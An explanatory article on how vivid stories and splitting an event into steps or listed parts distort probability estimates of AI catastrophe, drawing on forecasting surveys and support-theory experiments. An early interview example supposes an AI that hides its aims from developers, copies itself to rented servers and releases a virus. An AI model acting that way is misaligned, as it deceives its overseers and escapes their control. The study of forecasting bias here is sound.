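# How Narrative Detail and Step Decomposition Distort Probability Estimates of AI Catastrophe

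## What is being estimated, and how it can be distorted

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence does civilisation-scale harm, such as causing human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. Researchers, forecasters and company executives publish probabilities for such an event, often called "p(doom)". Because there are no past cases to count, these probabilities come from human judgment, and they can shift with the way someone describes the event. Forecasters who begin with a detailed story of an AI takeover may arrive at probabilities that are too high, while those who split the event into many steps and multiply the steps' probabilities may arrive at ones that are too low.

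An interviewer can ask someone how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100 in three ways. She can ask for a single number, which forecasters call a direct estimate. She can ask the same question after giving the person a few pages of fiction in which an AI system hides its aims from its developers, copies itself to rented servers and releases an engineered virus. Or she can ask for three probabilities: that somebody builds an AI capable of overpowering humanity; that such an AI tries to, if it exists; and that everyone is dead by 2100, if it exists and tries. Each of these is a stage, and their product is a staged estimate. Answers of 60%, 30% and 20% give 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036, or 3.6%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known estimate of AI risk has six stages.

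All three methods should yield the same answer, since the event is the same and the respondent knows the same facts about the world. An invented story is not evidence that its events will happen, but it may teach the reader something new, such as a method of attack, and then a higher answer can be a reasonable response to a new argument. The staged method works only if every route to extinction runs through all three stages. If terrorists could use an obedient AI to design the virus, multiplying the stage probabilities would leave out that route. Apart from these two cases, if a person says 4% when asked directly, 15% after the story and 0.5% by stages, at least two of those answers misstate what that person believes.

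### The rules of probability involved

A conditional probability, P(B|A), is the probability of B assuming that A has happened. For example, if nobody has looked at the first card in a shuffled pack, the probability that the second is an ace is 4/52. If the first is known to be an ace, the probability is 3/51, because three aces remain among 51 cards.

A conjunction is true only when all its parts are true. Its probability follows from the chain rule:

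P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The probability of drawing three aces in a row is therefore 4/52 × 3/51 × 2/50, or 1 in 5,525. Someone who used 4/52 for every draw would get 1 in 2,197, about two and a half times the correct probability. The answer to the interviewer's third question should likewise be conditional on a sufficiently powerful AI existing and having already turned on people. A conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts, because no factor can exceed 1.

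A disjunction is true when at least one of its parts is. Its probability is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), where the subtraction prevents double counting. For example, the probability that a card is a king or a heart is 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52. A disjunction is at least as probable as each of its parts, and it can be fairly likely even when every part is unlikely. If ten independent paths each have a 2% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. AI catastrophe is a disjunction of paths, each of which is a conjunction of steps. A takeover story describes one path in detail, so the story as told must be less probable than the general event it illustrates.

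Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. "The card is red" and "the card is a heart or a diamond" describe the same 26 cards, so both have probability 1/2. Few people would get this wrong, but the principle is harder to follow when one description of an AI catastrophe is four words long and the other lists the ways it could happen.

### Coherence and accuracy

A set of probabilities that obeys these rules is coherent, but it can still be badly inaccurate. A person in the Sahara who forecasts a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of no rain every morning is coherent but a terrible forecaster. If a set is incoherent, at least one of its probabilities is wrong, but the rules do not determine which. For example, if someone gives 3% to human extinction by 2100 and 2% to the death of more than a tenth of humanity by then, at least one of the numbers has to change, because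 the first event cannot happen without the second.

Everyday forecasts can be checked against outcomes and corrected. A weather service that sees rain on only half the days for which it predicted 70% can lower its forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied the same check to political experts, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the method as fixing an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford observes that waiting is unsatisfactory when the prediction is that everyone will die. Survival would also be only weak evidence about which forecast was better. If humanity reaches 2100, a forecaster who put the chance of extinction by then at 0.4% will have given survival a 99.6% chance, and one who said 10% will have given it 90%. The ratio is about 1.1, so a neutral observer should move only slightly towards the more optimistic forecaster. Geoffrey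 Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview that Harford quotes, and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Researchers can therefore study bias in these estimates only indirectly. They can randomly split a group in half and ask each half an equivalent question, worded differently. If the halves give different answers, the wording affected them, but this doesn't show which wording produced better answers. Researchers can also try the same methods on questions with known answers. This measures accuracy, but only for ordinary events, and applying the result to extinction means assuming that people make similar mistakes there.

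### Current estimates

Published probabilities range from less than 1% to more than 25%, partly because they refer to different events and deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record on short-range questions). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, published in September 2026, compares the experts' figures with the median forecast of four leading AI models.

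Other researchers have asked about different events. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which 272 experts gave anonymous ratings over several rounds and could revise them after seeing one another's reasons. The figures from prominent individuals come from September 2026 news reports, chiefly Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

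| Respondents and date | Event | Deadline | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, May–June 2026 (median) | AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Four AI models, September 2026 (median) | AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% | Forecasting Research Institute |
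| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% | Kauk |
| 241 language models, November 2026 (median) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% | Kauk |
| Delphi panel, late 2025 (mean) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from AI with dangerous capabilities | Late 2030 | 21.5% | Saeri and colleagues |
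| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | Human extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% | Axios |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind, September 2026 | Human extinction | None | At least 10% | The Jerusalem Post |
| Geoffrey Hinton, as reported September 2026 | Human extinction | None | 10–20% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% | Axios |

The Delphi figure is much higher than the expert panel's 0.3% for the same year, but a financial loss of $100 billion is enough to meet its threshold. The panel's answers vary as much with the severity of the event. When the institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%; the public said 35%. Definitions also change when estimates are repeated. The institute describes Amodei's 25%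 as a chance of human extinction, whereas Axios, to which Amodei gave the number, reports it as a chance that things go very badly.

Differences in definition don't explain all of the disagreement. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within a decade, which should be less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050, yet it is at least five times the median expert's 2%. AI researchers are just as divided among themselves. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, and a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%. The language models' answers varied far less, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. But Kauk does not treat these answers as independent estimates, because 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and the answers probably reflect published human estimates.

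The forecasts from the institute's panel can also be partly checked for coherence. Its experts gave separate forecasts for a world of slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Their median probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100 were 2% and 10%. The overall probability is an average of these conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each world is, so it should fall between them, as the panel's 5% does. If no other worlds were possible, the figures for 2100 would imply a 37.5% chance of rapid progress, while those for 2050 (1%, 5% and 2% overall) would imply 25%. This mismatch is not a serious problem, because intermediate worlds are possible and a group's medians need not follow the probability rules that each member's forecasts should. Even a perfect match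 would not show that the forecasts were accurate, since every figure could still be ten times too high.

### The 2022 tournament and its accuracy check

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument could bring such estimates closer together. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they wrote out their reasons, debated in teams and could earn money for persuading others. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. According to the summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential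 Risks"* reports a similar divide over extinction from any cause by 2100, which experts put at 6% and superforecasters at 1%.

Months of discussion changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by the rules of probability, but less so if they were trying to confirm what they already believed, with little fear that events would embarrass them. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave simpler explanations, including the slow exchange of written comments and the number of dropouts. Besides expertise, the two groups differed in their ties to effective altruism, a movement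 in which concern about AI extinction is common. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. It is also not known how much either group's estimates depended on the answer format, which made an enormous difference in a parallel survey of the public.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did so. Across that result and three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters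 had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%. All four results reflect unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Over all 38 questions, they were about equally accurate.

Forecasters have continued to misjudge AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year; AI had solved one by November.

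This record bears on one part of a catastrophe estimate, the arrival of very capable AI. Forecasters who expected it too late have a reason to raise their estimates, and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel indicates by how much, since its experts put the risk by 2100 five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. No benchmark result has tested whether such an AI would turn on people, or whether it would succeed. The tournament data don't help answer these questions either, because the institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030.

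## Support theory and the effect of listing an event's parts

Support theory is a psychological account of how people judge probabilities. In this account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and a more explicit description of the same event usually seems more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed it in *Support Theory* (1994) after finding that people often give different probabilities to two descriptions of one event. If the theory holds for AI risk, a forecaster who reads a list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe will tend to give a higher probability than one who reads only the words "AI catastrophe".

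In the standard example, one group of people put the probability that a death in the United States was from a natural cause at 58%. Another group judged narrower categories covering the same deaths and gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart attack and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. "Natural causes" is a packed description because it names the event in general terms, and the list of three causes is an unpacked one. Judgments are subadditive when people give the whole a lower probability than the total they give its parts, as they did here.

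### How the theory works

Tversky and Koehler call each description a hypothesis. A hypothesis's support, written s, measures how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. Support can come from data, such as a country's murder rate, or from an impression. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) gives the example of judging whether Jim studies engineering by how well his personality fits the stereotype of an engineering student. Two hypotheses can have different support even if they describe the same event. In an election, "the Democrat wins" and "the incumbent wins" may describe the same outcome but bring different evidence to mind.

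When exactly one of two hypotheses is true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A has support 3 and B has support 1, the person gives A a probability of 75% and B 25%. Only the ratio matters, so supports of 30 and 10 would produce the same probabilities. The formula also implies that the probabilities of two competing hypotheses add up to 100%, as they should.

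The theory departs from the rules of probability in how it treats lists. Suppose that B and C cannot both happen and together make up A. For example, A could be "homicide", B "homicide by an acquaintance" and C "homicide by a stranger". In the 1994 version, the list "B or C" had at least as much support as A, and exactly as much as B and C had when judged separately. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed the second assumption in 1997, which gives:

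s(A) ≤ s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C)

Under the left-hand inequality, naming an event's parts within a single question raises its support or leaves it unchanged. Later experiments found exceptions in which listing weak examples lowered the estimate. Under the right-hand inequality, asking about each part separately and adding up the answers can raise the total further. The 15-point gap in the death experiment combines both increases, so it does not show the size of either.

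Psychologists have proposed two causes. A list may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or it may make possibilities they already had in mind more salient and so increase the weight they give them. Both explanations assume that people don't normally work through the parts of a packed description. People may instead judge a whole category by its best-fitting example. Koehler and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked 46 Stanford students to rate how closely academic subjects were related, on a scale from 0 to 10. French literature scored 3.36 for its relation to the social sciences as a whole. This was close to its highest score for any of the four individual social sciences they asked about (3.50, for sociology) and well above its average across the four (2.80). Someone who hears "AI catastrophe" may likewise picture one kind of disaster and give little thought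 to the others.

### An invented AI example

Suppose a forecaster estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. For her, "catastrophe" has support 1 and "no catastrophe" has support 19, so she answers 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

An interviewer could instead ask about a catastrophe in which AI systems release an engineered virus, seize control of weapons, provoke a nuclear war, gradually take over the economy and government, or cause disaster in some other way. This is the same event, because the residual, "some other way", covers everything the four named paths leave out. If the list raises the support for catastrophe to 2, her answer becomes 2/21, or 9.5%.

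The interviewer can also unpack the good outcomes: nobody builds a sufficiently powerful AI, developers succeed in making it safe, operators notice a dangerous system and shut it down, an attempted takeover fails, or things go well for some other reason. If this second list raises the support for "no catastrophe" from 19 to 30, the forecaster's answer falls to 2/32, or 6.3%. If the support doubled to 38, the answer would fall back to 5%.

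| Description of catastrophe | Description of no catastrophe | Support | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed | Packed | 1 against 19 | 5% |
| Unpacked | Packed | 2 against 19 | 9.5% |
| Unpacked | Unpacked | 2 against 30 | 6.3% |
| Packed | Unpacked | 1 against 30 | 3.2% |

Asking about each path separately could produce an even higher figure. Suppose each of the four named paths has support 0.8 when she considers it alone, against 19.2 for everything else. She would then give each path 4%. If no two of the paths can occur together, their probabilities add up to 16%, not counting the residual.

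Listing an event's parts can raise a small probability by a large proportion. The ratio s(A)/s(B) is the odds of A, so doubling the support for A doubles its odds. This raises a probability of 5% to 9.5%, but it raises 50% only to 67% and 90% only to 95%. A list could therefore almost double the estimate of someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely but barely change the estimate of someone who already expects one.

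### Doctors, fault trees and missing possibilities

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested whether medical training protects against these effects. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University a short description of a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right side of her abdomen. A randomly chosen half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half also had appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease on their list. The researchers told all the doctors that the patient had only one condition, so their probabilities should add up to 100%.

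"None of the above" on the short list covered the three diagnoses added to the long list, plus everything "none of the above" covered there. Doctors with the short list gave these possibilities 50% on average, while those with the long list gave the same possibilities a total of 69%. That left less probability for the other diagnoses, and the average for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. The doctors with the short list almost certainly knew about appendicitis, a common cause of pain in that area, but they seem to have given it less weight because nobody had mentioned it.

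A similar problem arises with fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. A tree for a car that won't start might have branches for the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and "all other problems". If somebody removes the ignition branch, people using the tree should move its probability to "all other problems". *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) found that people were quite insensitive to what a tree left out. People also thought a branch more important when the researchers split it into two. However, adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects, so longer descriptions may not always raise estimates as much as the doctors' list did.

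The short list of diagnoses was in effect a fault tree with missing branches, so Redelmeier and colleagues reproduced the earlier finding in a different field and with trained professionals. A list of AI risks could mislead readers in the same two ways, by leading them to give too little weight to a path that the list omits and too much to one that its author has split into several entries.

Unpacking can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache to 148 medical students in Toronto, and asked whether they would order a CAT scan of her head. All the students read that many diagnoses were possible, but some were given only one example, sinusitis, which does not normally call for a scan. Of these students, 20% recommended a scan, compared with 32% of those whose examples also included a brain infection, bleeding around the brain and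 two other serious conditions.

### Probabilities that add up to more than 100%

Asking about every possible outcome separately gives a stricter test, because the probabilities of outcomes that exclude one another must add up to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, assigned at random. Their average estimates were 14% that he would die in hospital, 26% that he would leave hospital but die within a year, 55% that he would live between one and ten years, and 69% that he would live more than ten years. These add up to 164% (95% confidence interval 134% to 194%). The physicians probably didn't forget the other outcomes, since the outcomes are just periods of time. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the result to attention, because each question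 drew attention to one period and left the others unspecified.

Support theory explains such totals by what happens to the alternatives. A physician who judges whether the man will live more than ten years compares that outcome with a residual, "anything else", which packs three outcomes together. Koehler and colleagues write the support for a residual as a fraction of what its parts would have if judged separately:

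s(not A) = w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D)), with w between 0 and 1

If four outcomes each have support 1 and w is 0.5, each gets a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 × 3), or 40%, and the total is 160%. The total would be 100% only if w were 1.

To study what determines w, Koehler and colleagues asked 115 Stanford students and staff to guess which of four social sciences a college student was majoring in, given one course the student had taken. Only seven gave probabilities that added up to 100% or less. The totals were higher for courses typical of social science students, such as statistics, than for untypical ones, such as French literature. A typical course is evidence for all four majors, but it should not raise the total, because a student who has one major is less likely to have the others. Koehler and colleagues call the increase the enhancement effect.

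They explain it by supposing that people pay less attention to the alternatives when the hypothesis they are judging looks strong. In their model, w = 1 − βs(A), where β is a positive constant. For example, if β is 1 and four hypotheses each have support 0.2, w is 0.8 and the judged probabilities add up to 118%. If new evidence doubles the support for all four, w falls to 0.6 and the total rises to 143%.

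The same thing happened when people judged guilt. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) describes an experiment by Koehler and colleagues in which participants read about a murder with five possible suspects and judged the probability that each was guilty. These probabilities added up to more when the story contained more incriminating information about every suspect, even though only one could be guilty. Participants seem to have treated evidence against one suspect as though it barely weakened the case against the others. The crimes were fictional, so the results don't show how lawyers or juries would behave.

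News about AI can have the same effect as the extra information about the suspects. A report that AI systems have become much better at hacking and biology supports several paths to catastrophe, and a forecaster who judges the paths one by one might raise her probability for each. Unlike the suspects' probabilities of guilt, these can all justifiably rise together, because the probability of no catastrophe can fall. An excessive increase would therefore be harder to spot, since the total for all the paths might still be far below 100%.

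Brenner and Koehler also examined how people treat the individual parts of a residual. In their election example, someone judging whether a popular incumbent will win may think of reasons the incumbent could lose, such as a scandal, without considering each challenger's strengths. Someone judging a weak challenger is more likely to think about every rival in turn. Their four experiments showed that a possibility's weight depends on both the possibility itself and the residual that contains it. In an AI forecast that compares one vivid path with "everything else", the forecaster may therefore discount some of the omitted outcomes more than others.

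Totals above 100% are the best-replicated of these results. Brenner and Koehler list studies from 1974 onwards in which both non-experts and experts, including physicians and options traders, gave such totals for probabilities and relative frequencies. But Tversky and Koehler found the effect weaker for frequencies. In a 2003 study of chest pain diagnosis, 65% of the physicians gave subadditive estimates.

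### Other explanations

When people judge the probabilities of just two opposite outcomes, the total is usually close to 100%. It would be higher if people simply overestimated whatever an interviewer asked about. Redelmeier and colleagues used the same heart patient in a test with 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the chance that he would survive his stay in hospital, and half the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, for a total of 99%. Other researchers have mostly found the same with two hypotheses, though Brenner and Koehler cite some exceptions.

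People might also take the question as a hint. A doctor may reasonably suspect that nobody would ask about appendicitis unless it were a serious possibility. Tversky and Koehler tried to remove the hint by leaving the choice of question to chance. They asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The average estimates for the digits still added up to more than 100%. The physicians in Tel Aviv also had less reason to see a hint, because they knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that hints may contribute to the effect, but they do not accept that hints explain all of it. The hint may be stronger in AI forecasting, because a respondent could assume that an expert chose the listed paths for good reason.

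Random error in people's judgments could also produce some of this subadditivity, without any change in support.

### Search planners

Most of these experiments compared different groups of people, but Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, asked the same people for an estimate before and after they considered an event's parts. The participants were 32 men trained to plan searches for missing people, who had taken part in an average of 76 search and rescue incidents. Each saw a map of a forest where a deer hunter had gone missing, with a 29-square-kilometre search area marked on it, and estimated the probability that the hunter was inside the area and the probability that he was outside.

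Half the planners then estimated the probability of each of five ways the hunter could have left the area. These estimates added up to 72%, although the same planners had first put the probability that he was outside the area at 19% on average. The other half estimated the probability that he was in each of five segments of the search area. Their estimates added up to 107%, although they had given the whole area 82%. Of the 32 planners, 25 gave the parts a higher total than the whole.

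Hill then asked everyone about the whole again. Those who had considered the exits raised their average probability that the hunter was outside from 19% to 22%, while those who had considered the segments lowered theirs from 16% to 14%. The difference between the groups was small but statistically significant (p = 0.038), and only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate of the whole they had unpacked. This result needs replication because the study had so few participants. Experience did not appear to reduce the effect. Eight of the 16 more experienced planners showed it, compared with three of the 16 less experienced ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

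The planners' separate estimates added up to almost four times their original estimate, but the exercise changed their estimate of the whole by only three percentage points. An interviewer with a list of paths to AI catastrophe could therefore get a much higher figure by adding up a forecaster's probabilities for the separate paths than by showing her the list and asking for one overall probability.

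In a real search, underestimating the residual can waste time. When a team searches an area and finds nothing, it lowers that area's probability and raises the others using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose a team covers the whole search area, with a 70% chance of finding the hunter if he is there, and doesn't find him. If the planners had initially put the chance that he was outside the area at 5%, it should now rise to about 15%. If they had started at 20%, it should rise to about 45%, which is a much stronger reason to look elsewhere. Hill suggests that planners may keep searching the original area for too long because they have studied its segments in detail while treating the rest of the world as a single possibility.

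### Whether packed or unpacked answers are more accurate

Hill could not tell whether the planners' second estimates were better than their first, because the missing hunter was fictional. Support theory can't settle such a question either, because its formulas connect a person's answer to the support she sees for each hypothesis and have no term for the true probability. In the invented example, the answers of 5% and 9.5% would fit the theory equally well whether the real risk was 1% or 30%.

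Listing an event's parts raises the estimate of its probability whether that estimate was too low or too high, so it can make the estimate more or less accurate. About nine in ten deaths in the United States have natural causes, so the unpacked estimate of 73% was closer to the truth than the packed estimate of 58%. But the theory implies that listing murders, suicides and kinds of accident would have raised people's estimate for unnatural causes, moving it further from the truth. In the Tel Aviv experiment, the physicians' estimates for all four outcomes exceeded the frequencies in the medical literature.

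A list, like a story, can justify a higher estimate if it brings up a path the forecaster had overlooked, but not if it only makes a path she had already considered more vivid. She may know about a path and still not consider it when she answers, as the example of the doctors and appendicitis suggests. Her two estimates alone would not show whether she had overlooked a path the first time. An interviewer could learn more by asking her, before showing her the list, to write down every path she had considered. If the list added nothing to what she had written and her estimate still rose, salience would be the more likely explanation.

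Checking that a forecaster's probabilities add up to 100% would not help much. People forecasting AI catastrophe usually judge only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, and people's probabilities for two opposite outcomes tend to add up to 100% anyway.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors compare possibilities described at a similar level of detail, instead of comparing one specific diagnosis with an unspecified set of alternatives. An AI forecaster who follows this advice would consider the ways to avoid a catastrophe as carefully as the ways to cause one. This guards against a one-sided list but doesn't specify how many items to list on each side or how finely to divide them. Even if a forecaster lists five ways for things to go wrong and five for them to go right, one list could cover nearly all the likely outcomes on its side and the other only a few.

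## Conditions under which listing parts lowers an estimate

Contrary to support theory, listing some of an event's parts can lower people's estimate of its probability. Whether a list raises or lowers the estimate seems to depend on which parts it includes, how much they differ from one another and how easy the description is to take in.

### Typical and atypical examples

*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that people gave an event a lower probability when its description listed a few atypical examples and ended with a catch-all. Participants judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from disease, though both descriptions cover every disease, including cancer. Listing typical examples made no difference.

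The researchers explain this with what they call the narrow interpretation conjecture: listed examples can replace the ones people would otherwise have thought of, instead of adding to them as support theory assumes. Someone who hears "disease" thinks of typical fatal diseases, such as cancer and heart disease, while someone who reads the list thinks mostly about pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, and gives little thought to "any other disease". If the conjecture is right, typical examples should leave the estimate unchanged, because people already had them in mind. Atypical examples should lower it if they are weaker than the ones they replace, and raise it if they are stronger.

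An earlier experiment indicates how large the fall can be. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students in Britain and the United States eight questions. One was about Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated the probability that Sarah hates some types of pets. For others, the question included an example, either tarantulas, which a child might well hate, or horses, which few children do. Two more groups spent a minute memorising a list of words that included "tarantulas" or "horses", then answered the question without an example.

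| Where the example appeared | Strong example (tarantulas) | Weak example (horses) |
|---|---|---|
| In the question | 57.3% | 44.6% |
| In the memorised list | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| Nowhere | 56.2% | 56.2% |

A weak example in the question lowered the average by almost 12 percentage points, while the same example in the memorised list had no effect. Apparently horses had to be part of what the students were judging, not just something they had in mind. The averages come from only seven questions, because the researchers dropped one whose examples did not work as intended. The experiment also can't separate typicality from strength, since a tarantula is both a more typical hated pet and better evidence that Sarah hates a pet.

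Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014), in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, asked 152 Italian students how long they would need to format a document. Mentioning a quick part of the job, adding italics and boldface, lowered the estimates. Mentioning a slow part, inserting phonetic symbols, produced the highest average estimate, but it was not significantly higher than the average when no part was mentioned. The study is therefore better evidence that mentioning a small component lowers an estimate than that mentioning a large one raises it.

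People may also average the support for different examples instead of adding it, so that including a weaker example lowers the result. If two examples have support 4 and 1, adding gives 5, but averaging gives 2.5. Averaging would explain a result cited in the 2001 paper, in which people read about an outspoken, socially conscious woman named Linda and found "journalist" better supported than "journalist or realtor". This reversal did not occur when the question was about a randomly selected American. The paper suggests that people average when they judge by resemblance and add when they think about frequencies. AI catastrophe has no frequencies to think about, which might make averaging more likely.

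### Rises and falls in the same experiment

Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017), in *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, asked 84 people to imagine a photograph containing a table and to estimate the probability that it also contained an object beginning with C. Some versions of the question listed typical objects (a chair, a computer and a curtain), some listed atypical ones (a cannon, a cow and a canoe), and some listed none. Listing typical objects raised the estimates, and listing atypical ones lowered them. The rise agrees with support theory, but not with Sloman and colleagues' finding that typical examples have no effect.

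Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, offer an explanation that allows for both. They propose that people think of possibilities one after another, each similar to the last, and that a list determines where they start. People who start from "chair" move on to other likely objects beginning with C, while those who start from "canoe" easily stray to objects that don't, and so judge an object beginning with C less likely. The starting point should matter less the longer people think, but the researchers only partly confirmed their predictions about time pressure and mental load.

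In the photograph experiment, all participants then answered a second question, which asked about objects beginning with C or R and named no examples. People who had just seen the atypical objects also gave lower estimates on this question, while the typical objects had no detectable lasting effect. The memorised words in the 2001 experiment had no such influence, perhaps because those students had not yet used them in a judgment. In a survey about AI, a question with far-fetched examples could therefore lower people's answers to the next question, even a neutrally worded one.

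### Descriptions that are harder to process

A list can lower an estimate even if its examples are not weak. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) report six studies in which a more detailed description often made an event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. For example, "a 2, a 4 or a 6" describes the same die rolls as "an even number" but takes longer to read. Redden and Frederick found that added detail makes an event seem more complicated, and that people treat this as a sign that the event is unlikely.

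This fluency effect works against the reminding effect in support theory, and which is stronger probably depends on what the reader already knows. A list of paths to AI catastrophe might bring several new possibilities to mind for a member of the public. It would add few for a safety researcher who already knows the paths, so the added complexity could have more influence on the researcher's estimate.

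### Lists that give each path a probability

Reports on risk often give a probability for each cause. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor found in 13 experiments that this made the overall outcome seem less likely, which they named the Unlikelihood Effect. In one scenario, people read that everyone had a 58% chance of a flea bite that causes an infection. Some then read that one flea species accounted for the whole 58%, while others read that seven species each accounted for a small share. The second group judged infection less likely. According to Rady News' *The more specifics people have on potential dangers* (2022), the effect also made people think they were less likely to win something.

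In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed these experiments and ran six of their own. In most of the original experiments, most people who saw a breakdown still answered close to the correct total, but a minority with very low answers pulled the average down. People's explanations of their answers showed that some had averaged the percentages instead of adding them. The difference between the groups was 0.70 standard deviations in a repeat of the flea experiment and 0.23 in a version with a pie chart. It disappeared when people first solved a similar addition problem.

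The chart helped less in a scenario with 21 causes and no stated total, where it reduced the effect from 1.39 standard deviations to 0.87. A report that gives ten paths to AI catastrophe a 1% chance each, without an overall figure, would resemble this scenario more than the one with the fleas.

### Similar and diverse examples

Lists of equally typical and probable examples can still produce different estimates. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai) reports four experiments with a total of 1,115 participants. In one question, people estimated the probability that an Italian businessman would travel in the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Others read the same question with Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. The researchers used pilot ratings to match the cities for typicality and probability,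 so the lists would differ mainly in variety.

In a pilot with 86 people, diverse lists received an average of about 55% across 12 such questions, and similar lists received 49%. A repeat with 131 people gave 54% and 49%. The researchers call this difference the diversity effect and tested two explanations for it.

People might misread a list of similar examples as a narrower question, such as one about only Eastern European cities. To check this, the researchers asked 102 people whether particular facts, such as a trip to Stockholm, would fit the description. The two lists led to significantly different readings for three of the 12 categories, all vague ones such as "scientific field". However, the diversity effect was about as large in the other nine.

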